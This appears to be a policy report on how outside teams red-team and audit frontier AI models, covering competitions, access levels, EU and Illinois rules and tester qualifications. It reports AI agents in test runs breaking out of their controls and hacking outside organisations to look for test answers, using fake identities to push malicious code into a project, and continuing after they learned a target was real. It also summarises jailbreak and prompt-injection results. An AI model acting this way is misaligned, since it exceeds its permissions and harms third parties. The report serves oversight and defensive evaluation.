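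Web browsers provide better data, because their developers have run bug bounties alongside internal testing for years. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that internal teams, outside bug hunters and real attackers had discovered significantly different kinds of flaw in Chromium and Firefox. The paper concluded that bug hunters complement internal teams, but that companies should pay them more to look for the kinds of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit. Outsiders can therefore add a great deal and still miss what attackers find. Jailbreaks may not follow the same pattern, but a developer could check by comparing its own findings with an outside team's.

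### Estimating what both teams missed

If two teams test the same version, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the flaws that the first team found. If its 15 flaws are also a quarter of all those in the system, the total is about 60. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of shared flaws (20 × 15 / 5 = 60). Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so by this estimate they have missed about 30.

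With so few shared flaws, the estimate depends heavily on luck. It would be 100 if the teams had shared three flaws and about 38 if they had shared eight.

The method also assumes that the second team is no more likely to find flaws the first team found than flaws it missed. This is often wrong, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, 10 easy and 90 hard. The first team finds 6 easy flaws and 14 hard ones, and the second finds 6 easy and 9 hard. If the teams work independently, both should find about 3.6 of the same easy flaws (6 × 6 / 10) and 1.4 of the same hard ones (14 × 9 / 90), or 5 in all.

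The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 60. But the system has 100 flaws, and 70 remain unseen instead of 30. When both teams favor the same easy flaws, the estimate is too low and the system looks more thoroughly tested than it is.

The estimate can also be too high if the internal team concentrates on the model and the outsiders on the software around it, because their findings will overlap little. Outsiders with different expertise are therefore more useful for finding new flaws, but their findings are less suitable for this calculation.

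The estimate also requires both teams to test the same version. Suppose the developer fixes three of the five shared flaws before the second team starts. That team then finds 12 flaws, including 2 on the first team's list, and the estimate rises to 20 × 12 / 2 = 120, although the system has fewer flaws than before. If the developer fixes all 20 of the first team's flaws, the lists don't overlap and the formula requires dividing by zero.

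A developer could avoid this by having both teams test the same version and record their findings separately before anyone fixes the flaws. The teams would also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw, since two jailbreaks with different wording may exploit the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic published no overlap figures in their accounts of the 2025 and 2026 tests, so outsiders can't make even this rough estimate for their models.

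## What skills does red-teaming a frontier model take?

Red-teaming a frontier model takes several skills, and one person is unlikely to have them all. The best known is writing prompts that get past a model's refusals. A team also needs people who can decide which attackers to worry about, bring out everything the model can do, recognize a dangerous answer and work out what the results prove. AI systems can now do much of the attacking, but in the published tests people still choose the target and judge what a success means.

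### Seven tasks

| Task | Skill | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model the threat | Knowledge of attackers and their methods | Who might misuse the model, and what help do they lack? |
| Attack the model | Experience of jailbreaking language models | Can such a person get past the refusals and filters? |
| Elicit its abilities | Machine-learning engineering | What could the model do without safeguards and with good tools? |
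| Attack the product | Security of AI agents and ordinary software | Is there a way in through connected data or programs? |
| Check the content | Biology, chemistry, nuclear science or cyber operations | Is the answer correct, and does it cover the hard part? |
| Measure the results | Statistics | How many trials were there, and what do they rule out? |
| Judge severity | Several of the above together | How much harm could the finding do? |

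Skill at one task doesn't imply skill at another. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which crowdworkers attacked an AI assistant. Some wrote attacks that only an expert could evaluate, and the researchers weren't sure the workers had that expertise. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found successful types of attack that were missing from the published data. They suggested asking outside organizations with specialist knowledge to test the model.

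### A test of biological safeguards, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot's safeguards would stop someone with an undergraduate biology degree from getting usable help with a biological weapon. This example shows how the tasks depend on one another.

A threat modeler first describes what the attacker knows, what equipment they can get, how long they will keep trying, and where they would get stuck. Without this description, the team may waste time on textbook facts or on the questions of a trained virologist, who needs the model less. The threat modeler decides that the attacker would spend 40 hours and picks a few stages of the work that would defeat most novices.

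A biologist writes requests about those stages, along with a confidential guide to what a correct and useful answer would contain. Without the guide, testers might count a fluent but wrong answer as a success, or overlook a dangerous one because it is short and dull.

Next, a machine-learning engineer prepares a version of the model without safeguards as the positive control, and looks for the settings and tools that produce its best answers. If the engineer does this badly, the unguarded model will also answer poorly, and the team may conclude that the model knows too little to be dangerous.

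Six jailbreaking specialists then attack the guarded model for 40 hours each, without sharing notes. If they lack skill, all six may fail and make weak safeguards look strong. Meanwhile, a security specialist checks whether the safeguards also cover uploaded files, web searches and the interface that business customers use. Without this check, the developer could test the chat window thoroughly and still miss a way around it.

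Suppose five of the six campaigns fail and one produces an answer that matches the biologist's guide. Someone untrained in statistics might count all 3,000 prompts the testers sent and report a success rate of 1 in 3,000. The statistician counts campaigns and reports 1 in 6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 64% because there are so few trials.

The team then has to judge how serious the one successful attack is. The biologist checks whether the answer is accurate and whether it adds anything to what a search engine would provide. The specialist who obtained the answer tests whether the method works again and for other requests, and the threat modeler considers whether a novice could act on the answer. A team that can't judge this might treat a textbook fact as a serious danger or list a real danger among minor bugs. The team's report should state the testers' backgrounds, hours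 and instructions so readers can tell what kind of attacker the test represents.

### How results vary with the testers

Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that red-teaming results depend on the team and its instructions, citing *STAR* by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024). *STAR* describes a way to spread testers evenly over a set of harms, in which a program fills in a template to give each tester a particular rule to break and, in some cases, a demographic group to target. *STAR* also notes that very few red-teaming reports document who the testers were. Outsiders therefore usually can't check how a team's makeup affected its findings.

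In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues pointed out that organizers may be biased in which experts they select for red-teaming, while crowdworkers are short of time, computing power and relevant knowledge. They thought a team of both might avoid some of these problems.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests experimentally how instructions affect red-teaming. The researchers reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI, to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The same AI attacker, using the same method, followed each of the 45 versions to produce 100 attacks. The researchers tried every attack on five open-weight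 models, making 22,500 attempts in all.

The wording of the instructions alone changed how often attacks succeeded. Instructions that named a broad harm or a very specific one worked better than those in between, and short or long instructions worked better than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

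The finding about detail is firmer than those about length, examples and definitions, because the researchers varied detail directly. The other three differed only because the five original texts differed, so something else about those texts could explain their apparent effects. The instructions were written for people, but an AI followed them, and people might respond differently. A higher success rate is also not always better, since a definition may lower the rate by keeping the attacker away from easy but trivial requests.

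*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues cited by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that defenses do not yet reliably withstand human attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Repeated tries also make attacks more likely to succeed. The organizers of the 2025 agent competition replayed a selection of successful attacks on 19 models. A single try per scenario made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten tries the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so a tester starting from nothing would need more tries.

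### The 2025 agent competition

A red-teaming competition ran on Gray Swan's platform from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The entrants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for a share of $171,800 in prizes, and every model failed in every kind of scenario. The rules banned automation tools (Gray Swan, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*), so the results reflect what people could do by hand.

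A small minority produced most of the successes. On Gray Swan's final *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, the top ten entrants had 8,955 successes, about 14% of the total. The top 50, roughly 2.5% of entrants, had 31,411, about half, and the top 100 had 45,772, about 74%. The true shares could be higher, because the list counts only one success per person for each scenario and model. Five people tied at 924, which suggests they had run out of new combinations to break. One of the five worked in application security at the game company Blizzard, according to Gray Swan, which then hired this person as a red-team engineer.

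A follow-up competition had 464 entrants, who made about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 of them successful. The 50 entrants with the most successes accounted for about 88% of all successes, and the 50 with the most attempts accounted for about 88% of all attempts (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). If these were mostly the same people, they had more successes largely because they made more attempts.

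What a red team finds depends on who is on it as well as on persistence. One entrant wrote all 63 versions of the most widely effective attack, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. A random selection of ten entrants would have had a 98% chance of leaving this person out. Others might eventually have found the same attack, but a small team without the right person can easily miss a serious weakness.

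The 2025 results also show why testing agents takes security knowledge as well as skill with chatbots. In some scenarios, entrants chatted with the agent directly. In others, they used indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differed, but a team that tested only the chat would have missed the more successful type of attack.

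Judging the results also took skill. Programs and AI models judged each submission first. Entrants who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at UK AISI. Zou and colleagues checked some of the 62,000 accepted submissions and found successes that a careful human judge would have rejected. In one scenario, the agent was forbidden to speak French, and an entrant won by getting it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. In another, an attack was supposed to count only if the agent knowingly overcharged for insulin, but some entrants had misled it into thinking that the price was fair.

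### From a harmful answer to human uplift

Red-teamers usually stop once a model has produced something harmful. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that this doesn't show whether anyone could use the output. It may be wrong, already available in a library, or not supply the practical skill that a novice lacks. A red team looking for forbidden content would also miss any help that a model could give an attacker through a series of answers that each look innocent.

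Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to measure "harmful capability uplift", which is how much more harm a person can do with a model than with conventional tools. In their design, one group attempts a task with a search engine and other ordinary resources, a second group attempts it with the model's help, and the model also attempts it alone. The uplift ratio is the second group's performance divided by the first's, so a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with the model. The model's solo attempt shows whether the people in the second group contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work.

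A study like this needs people who know how to run experiments on human subjects. They must recruit participants who resemble the attackers in the threat model, and keep the conditions comparable. They can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need subject experts to devise a substitute, such as a harmless laboratory procedure that demands similar skills. They must then show that performance on the substitute predicts performance on the dangerous task, which may be the hardest part because they can't test the dangerous task itself.

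Statistics matter even more here than in an ordinary red-team test. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend a sample large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. Suppose 2% of novices can complete a task with a search engine and 10% can do so with the model, a fivefold uplift. By the standard formula, the study needs about 220 people in each group. Detecting a threefold uplift, from 2% to 6%, would take about 620 per group. With only ten people per group, even if the model raised the success rate to 10%, there would be a 35% chance that nobody using it succeeded, and the researchers might wrongly report that the model was harmless.

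Small samples can also make a model's effect look too large. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model gives people a new ability. But in a small study, an infinite ratio may be luck. If the true success rate without the model is 2%, a group of 20 will have no successes about two-thirds of the time.

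Vaccaro and colleagues judged that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control conditions or used inconsistent methods. Large studies can take months, by which time the developer may have released another model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict the uplift from minor new versions, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying.

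### How much of the attacking AI now does

Most published red-teaming methods are now automated. Of the 228 works in the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues, 190 describe automated approaches. In their own experiment, AI models rewrote the instructions, carried out the attacks and judged the results, while people chose the harms, the original instructions and the method of attack. The choice of method mattered because the attacker's first drafts failed and worked only after a program had refined them repeatedly.

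Automated attacks also work on the strongest safeguards, as UK AISI's method for generating universal jailbreaks showed in February 2026. AI may already be better than most specialists at conventional hacking. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page summarizes a December 2025 study with Stanford University in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals in real-world penetration tests, at a fraction of the cost.

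Human skill still helps in attacking safeguards. UK AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, although OpenAI's best automated attack eventually failed. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's combinations of jailbreak techniques worked far more often than random ones, but this doesn't show that experts outperform a capable AI attacker. AI developers are also still paying for human talent. In October 2026, Gray Swan and leading AI labs announced a $300,000 challenge to find new red-teamers.

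Automation makes it easy to repeat an attack, but repeated runs of one AI attacker, like human teams with the same training, may all miss the same weakness. Someone has to notice this and bring in a different attacker, human or AI.

These studies measured how well AI attacks, so they don't show how well it would do the other tasks. AI may be able to draft a threat model or check a biology answer, but a developer would need experts, including government experts where the knowledge is secret, to establish that its judgments are reliable. And a study of human uplift will always need human participants, because it measures their performance.

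## What access and protection do outside testers need?

The access a developer gives outside testers determines what they can check. With an ordinary account, a tester can find out whether the current chatbot refuses a request, but not whether the company ran the tests described in its safety report. Testers also need enough time, and protection from lawsuits and account bans. Since the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test broke into other organizations' systems, testers have also had to show that their test environments are secure.

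### What each level of access lets a tester check

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into levels, from none before release up to white-box access. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors see the company's records and interview its staff. Each kind of access provides evidence about different claims, for example:

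| Access | What the tester can do | A claim the tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Use the released system as a customer | Ordinary users can't easily get this help today |
| Black-box, before release | Send requests to the unreleased model | A skilled team can't get this help in 200 hours |
| Black-box, safeguards removed | Question a version without refusals or filters | The model knows too little to help even if its safeguards fail |
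| Grey-box | See some internal signals and filter decisions, and train the model further | Further training doesn't bring out dangerous abilities |
| White-box | Examine and change all of the model's internals | The model isn't hiding an ability during tests |
| Design documents and test logs | Compare the company's records with its public statements | The company ran its tests as described |
| Staff interviews | Ask how people made decisions | Managers followed the release rules in practice |

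When testers have only the public product, its filters can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may keep them from sending enough requests for a reliable result. Any danger they find is also already on the market. Black-box access before release lets testers find dangers before the public is exposed to them, and a version without safeguards lets them see what the filters would hide. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so the results still depend on the tester's skill.

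Grey-box access lets testers make some measurements with far fewer tries. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word before it produces one. If it gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sees only the text may need tens of thousands of tries to measure that rate. A tester who also sees the probabilities can multiply those for each word in the answer to get the rate directly, though other wordings need their own calculation. With white-box access, testers can attack the model by altering its internal signals. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such attacks uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had missed.

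Documents help testers interpret their results. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, testers may be able to tell from its standing instructions whether it lacked the knowledge or had been instructed to refuse. But companies sometimes share very little. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Full test reports would have let METR check this itself.

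### The EU Code's terms and reported practice

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Information includes relevant training data and past test results. The computing budget must allow for long tests and repeats, and engineers must be available to help fix bugs that could make the model look less capable than it is.

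The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations. Its wording allows a shorter test if the company can justify it, although Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a requirement. Companies must not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analyzing the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs without express permission. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, and the same test would then show only the effect of that training.

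"Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the Code doesn't specify which standard applies to which models. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the results, but a company could interpret the Code as requiring less.

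In practice, outside evaluators have often had much less time. They had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the time in the Code's example. Both models date from 2025, before the Commission could enforce the underlying law. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a 20-day test, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

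Some testing avoids this deadline. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 as ongoing work not tied to a single launch. Signatories must also tell the Commission's AI Office what access they gave outside evaluators, so officials can compare companies even if the public can't.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) combine access, time and the auditor's independence into a single scale. The dates and costs are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs highly uncertain.

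| Level | Duration and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that need expert elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done | $300,000 to $600,000 |
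| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access to key systems, safety cases, decision records and staff | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results | Secret models; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
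| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor largely trusts what the company says about anything outside the system under test. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers receive. AAL-3 also requires tracking how the company uses its chips (compute accounting), so that it can't train a large model in secret. AAL-4 is meant for parties who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty.

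Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They want auditors to examine a company's internal models as well as its flagship model, because the internal models may have fewer controls.

### Developers' objections

Deeper access increases the risk of theft, and at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. Someone who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and with white-box access might reconstruct some of its weights. An evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards, or leak notes on how to bypass them. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally pass trade secrets from one to another.

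Charnock and colleagues say that testers can do much grey-box and some white-box work remotely while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. For more sensitive material, the developer can bring testers on site, give them monitored computers and temporary accounts, and record which files they open. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. A company can also split an audit so that no single outsider sees everything.

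These measures protect weights better than ideas, because testers will remember any useful training method they learn. Much of the case for them rests on experience in other industries. A newer technique, the secure enclave, is a sealed computing environment in which a tester can examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

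Developers may also object that supervising outsiders takes staff time and delays releases. A standard agreement and a single contact person would reduce the work but wouldn't shorten a four-week test.

Rigid rules are a harder problem, because standards often take years to change while AI can change within months, and companies may learn to satisfy a fixed checklist without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and propose that rules set the goals of an audit while auditors choose and update the methods. They want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against a company, as financial auditors do, and they want independent mediators to settle disputes.

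### Legal protection and the right to publish

Good-faith testers use many of the same methods as attackers. Developers' terms of service often forbid these methods, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak risks losing their account or facing legal action. A developer could also sue an auditor whose unfavorable report drives down the developer's share price. Most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine, so they might sensibly turn down the riskiest systems.

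Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects people who meet stated conditions. To qualify, testers would have to follow agreed rules of engagement, report flaws responsibly and refrain from taking or misusing sensitive data. Brundage and colleagues caution against making the protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable for harm the audit should have caught.

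Signatories to the EU Code make a narrower promise. After release, they give selected independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models applies here as it does before release. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

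This promise appears not to cover an uninvited tester who jailbreaks the public chatbot. It also binds only the company, so a prosecutor could still bring charges, and a third party could still sue if a test damaged its computers.

The Code requires the company to have a public procedure for reporting flaws, and evaluators must follow it. Under that procedure, the company can't block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. This gives engineers time to fix a jailbreak before others can copy it, while limiting how long the company can withhold unfavorable findings.

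These terms apply to testing after release. Before release, access usually depends on contracts that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence what testers publish and when. Public procedures for reporting flaws are common in cybersecurity, but Brundage and colleagues were still calling for similar norms in AI in January 2026.

### The test-environment incidents of 2026

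In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got around the controls separating them from the internet during an internal hacking test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, largely to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. An AAL-1 auditor examining the next product would probably not have seen that model.

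Defenders, like testers, sometimes need models with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face's defenders then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable to help analyze the attack, but both refused, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), and Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models reached these systems without breaking out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside testing company that ran it, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline in a simulation, so they initially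 assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One model stopped once it realized its target was real, but an older one continued.

OpenAI (2026) reported a similar breach during its own tests with Irregular. Meta disclosed another and blamed it on a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

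UK AISI connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

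All these tests measured what the models could do, so the testers switched off safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents.

Nobody monitored these tests closely enough. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic, Irregular nor the organizations Anthropic reached had noticed them before the July review. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May but didn't grasp their importance. OpenAI now says that if its existing monitoring had covered these tests, it would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

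### Securing the testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them in August under new conditions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) asks testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep those models off the internet by default and to verify this before every test. It says testers should first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and fix any weakness it finds. They should also state which systems are off limits and run a monitor that can end the test immediately.

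The task must also be solvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face breach, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some of UK AISI's agents also wrongly concluded that their task had no permitted solution. Others misbehaved even with the right instructions, so containment will still be needed after the tasks are fixed.

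Keeping agents offline makes a test safer but less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. UK AISI still plans to allow internet access when its staff can justify it, with finer controls and live monitoring.

Security can also conflict with the confidentiality that testers need. Anthropic found its incidents by rereading stored transcripts. In an independent evaluation, the Code would allow this only with the evaluator's permission. Anthropic's new conditions partly avoid the conflict by having testers run the monitor themselves. But the developer still sets the conditions, and could use them to turn away a tester whose findings it fears. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediators, who would be useful here.

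Testers and developers also need to agree on how quickly to report an incident. UK AISI detected its agents' activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI says it learned of its model's involvement only on August 3. OpenAI has promised clearer notification rules. The Code normally gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the five days start only when the company learns that its model was involved.

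## Who is qualified, and who decides?

European and Illinois rules both require outside testers or auditors to be competent and independent. But neither sets an exam or names an official who must approve them in advance. The company under test chooses the testers, judges their qualifications and often pays them. A randomized trial among factories in India suggests that such an arrangement can lead even competent auditors to file false reports.

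### What the rules require

The European Commission's Code of Practice sets one standard for all model evaluation teams and further conditions for external ones. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets conditions for the auditors who will check developers' compliance from 2028.

| | EU Code, all evaluation teams | EU Code, outside evaluators | Illinois auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
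| Competence | Technical skill combined with knowledge of the risk. Indications are a PhD, recognized peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience; a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' relevant work | Significant expertise in the risk, plus skill and experience in evaluating models | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety |
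| Independence | None required | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and freedom from its control in reaching conclusions | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results |
| Confidentiality | Security measures set by the company | Appropriate information security, and a promise to protect any trade secrets they need to see | The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require work on its premises |
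| Who judges first | The company | The company | The developer |
| Who can object later | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office | The state attorney general |

The European qualifications are only indicative, and any one of them can be enough. If a field is too new for anyone to have three years' experience, equivalent study or work in a related field counts. The list doesn't include a record of breaking AI systems, but a self-taught jailbreaker could qualify through "equivalent" experience if the company accepts it. A virologist with a doctorate has one of the listed qualifications even without ever having attacked a chatbot, although the rest of the team would then have to supply the technical skill.

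The company may also take an outside evaluator's word that it has enough staff. The AI Office can later ask for a detailed description of the evaluations and the reasons for key decisions, so a company that hired an obviously weak team would have to defend its choice, though the model may have been on sale for months by then.

The company's judgment matters even more because the Code exempts companies from outside evaluation if they search for qualified evaluators and fail to appoint any. A company that sets very strict standards could reject every candidate and release the model without outside evaluation. Strict qualifications can therefore lead to less testing, unless someone other than the company decides who meets them.

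The European AI Office has been working on more precise criteria. Its *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The tentative date was July 15, less than three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and no final criteria appear to have followed by early December. Applicants could cite experience of high-quality evaluations, including red-teaming, or influential writing on AI governance. The workshop did not cover experts the Commission may appoint to test a model, so Europe could end up with different standards for the two groups.

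The Illinois audit provision doesn't specify to whom an auditor must demonstrate competence. The developer decides first, by hiring the auditor. The state's attorney general could presumably argue later that the developer had hired an incompetent one, and a court might then have to decide what competence means.

Whoever decides whether an auditor is qualified would have little guidance. The statute tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet produced universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The statute's one example of competence concerns hiring, so a large accounting firm that has contracted with AI safety experts clearly fits it, but a new firm founded by such experts might have to argue that employing its own founders counts.

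Illinois does give officials some means of checking. The audit report must list the people involved, describe their methods and conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that requiring a signature improved financial audits. The developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or security but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

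### Certificates for individuals

A regulator could require testers to hold a professional certificate. ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, introduced one called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. People who already have an auditing qualification can earn it by passing a multiple-choice exam. The certificate is relevant to the work Illinois requires, such as checking whether a company followed its own procedures, but it is weak evidence that the holder can get past a model's safeguards.

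Practical exams come closer to showing who is qualified. The security-training company OffSec has long offered a penetration-testing certificate for which candidates spend almost 24 hours breaking into a set of computers. That helps prepare them to attack the software around a language model, but getting past the model's refusals is a different task. An equivalent exam for jailbreaking would also go out of date quickly. A candidate who passed in 2025 would have shown mastery of that year's attacks, but not of the automated method that UK AISI announced in February 2026.

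To validate a certificate, researchers would have to give holders and non-holders the same flawed systems and see whether the holders found more flaws. No published study appears to have done this for any certificate in AI auditing or red-teaming. Until one does, a certificate shows only that its holder learned the syllabus. Requiring one would also exclude skilled people who never took the exam.

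### Standards for organizations

Accreditation can apply to a whole organization. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify other companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for handling AI. Such accreditation can show that a firm keeps good records, protects confidential material and deals with conflicts of interest. A developer has good reason to want these assurances before it lets outsiders see an unreleased model.

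Accreditation would not show whether the firm still employs anyone who can break the model. In the follow-up agent competition described earlier, one entrant wrote every version of the most widely effective attack. If such a person resigned from an accredited firm, the firm could keep its accreditation because its procedures would stay the same, but it might miss the next serious flaw.

Evaluators have also begun to write standards for their own work. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the forum's public launch in San Diego, describes a network of leading independent evaluation organizations and announces a new standard. Speakers came from METR, RAND, SecureBio and other groups. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting document, AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

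As described, AEF-1 mainly covers the terms on which an evaluator works. Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the developer, and their pay must not depend on what they find. They choose their own methods. Readers should be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, how much access the evaluators had and whether the developer restricted publication. This information would help a regulator spot a test that a developer had controlled too tightly, but an unskilled red team could meet all of these conditions. There also appears to be no published evidence that evaluations under AEF-1 find more flaws than others.

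Governments have also issued guidance. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which sets out best practice for third-party evaluators. The network has ten members, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers existing tests that software can run and score, because new evaluators will probably start with these. It excludes red-teaming, so evaluators who follow it still have no official guidance on how to attack a safeguard. It also excludes assessments by subject experts, studies of human uplift and the interpretation of results.

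### Testing the testers

The most direct way to find out whether a team can break AI systems is to have it try, and an accrediting body that did this wouldn't need to consider where the team's members had studied. It could prepare guarded models with weaknesses it knows about, as positive controls, and mix in others believed to be sound so that teams can't pass by reporting a flaw in every model.

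The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose the body gives each team five flawed systems and accredits those that break at least four. A strong team that breaks 90% of such systems would pass 92% of the time, and a mediocre team that breaks half of them would pass 19% of the time. If 5 strong teams and 20 mediocre ones applied, about 4.6 strong and 3.8 mediocre teams would pass on average, so almost half of the accredited teams would be mediocre. With ten flawed systems and a pass mark of eight, about 4.6 strong teams and 1.1 mediocre ones would pass.

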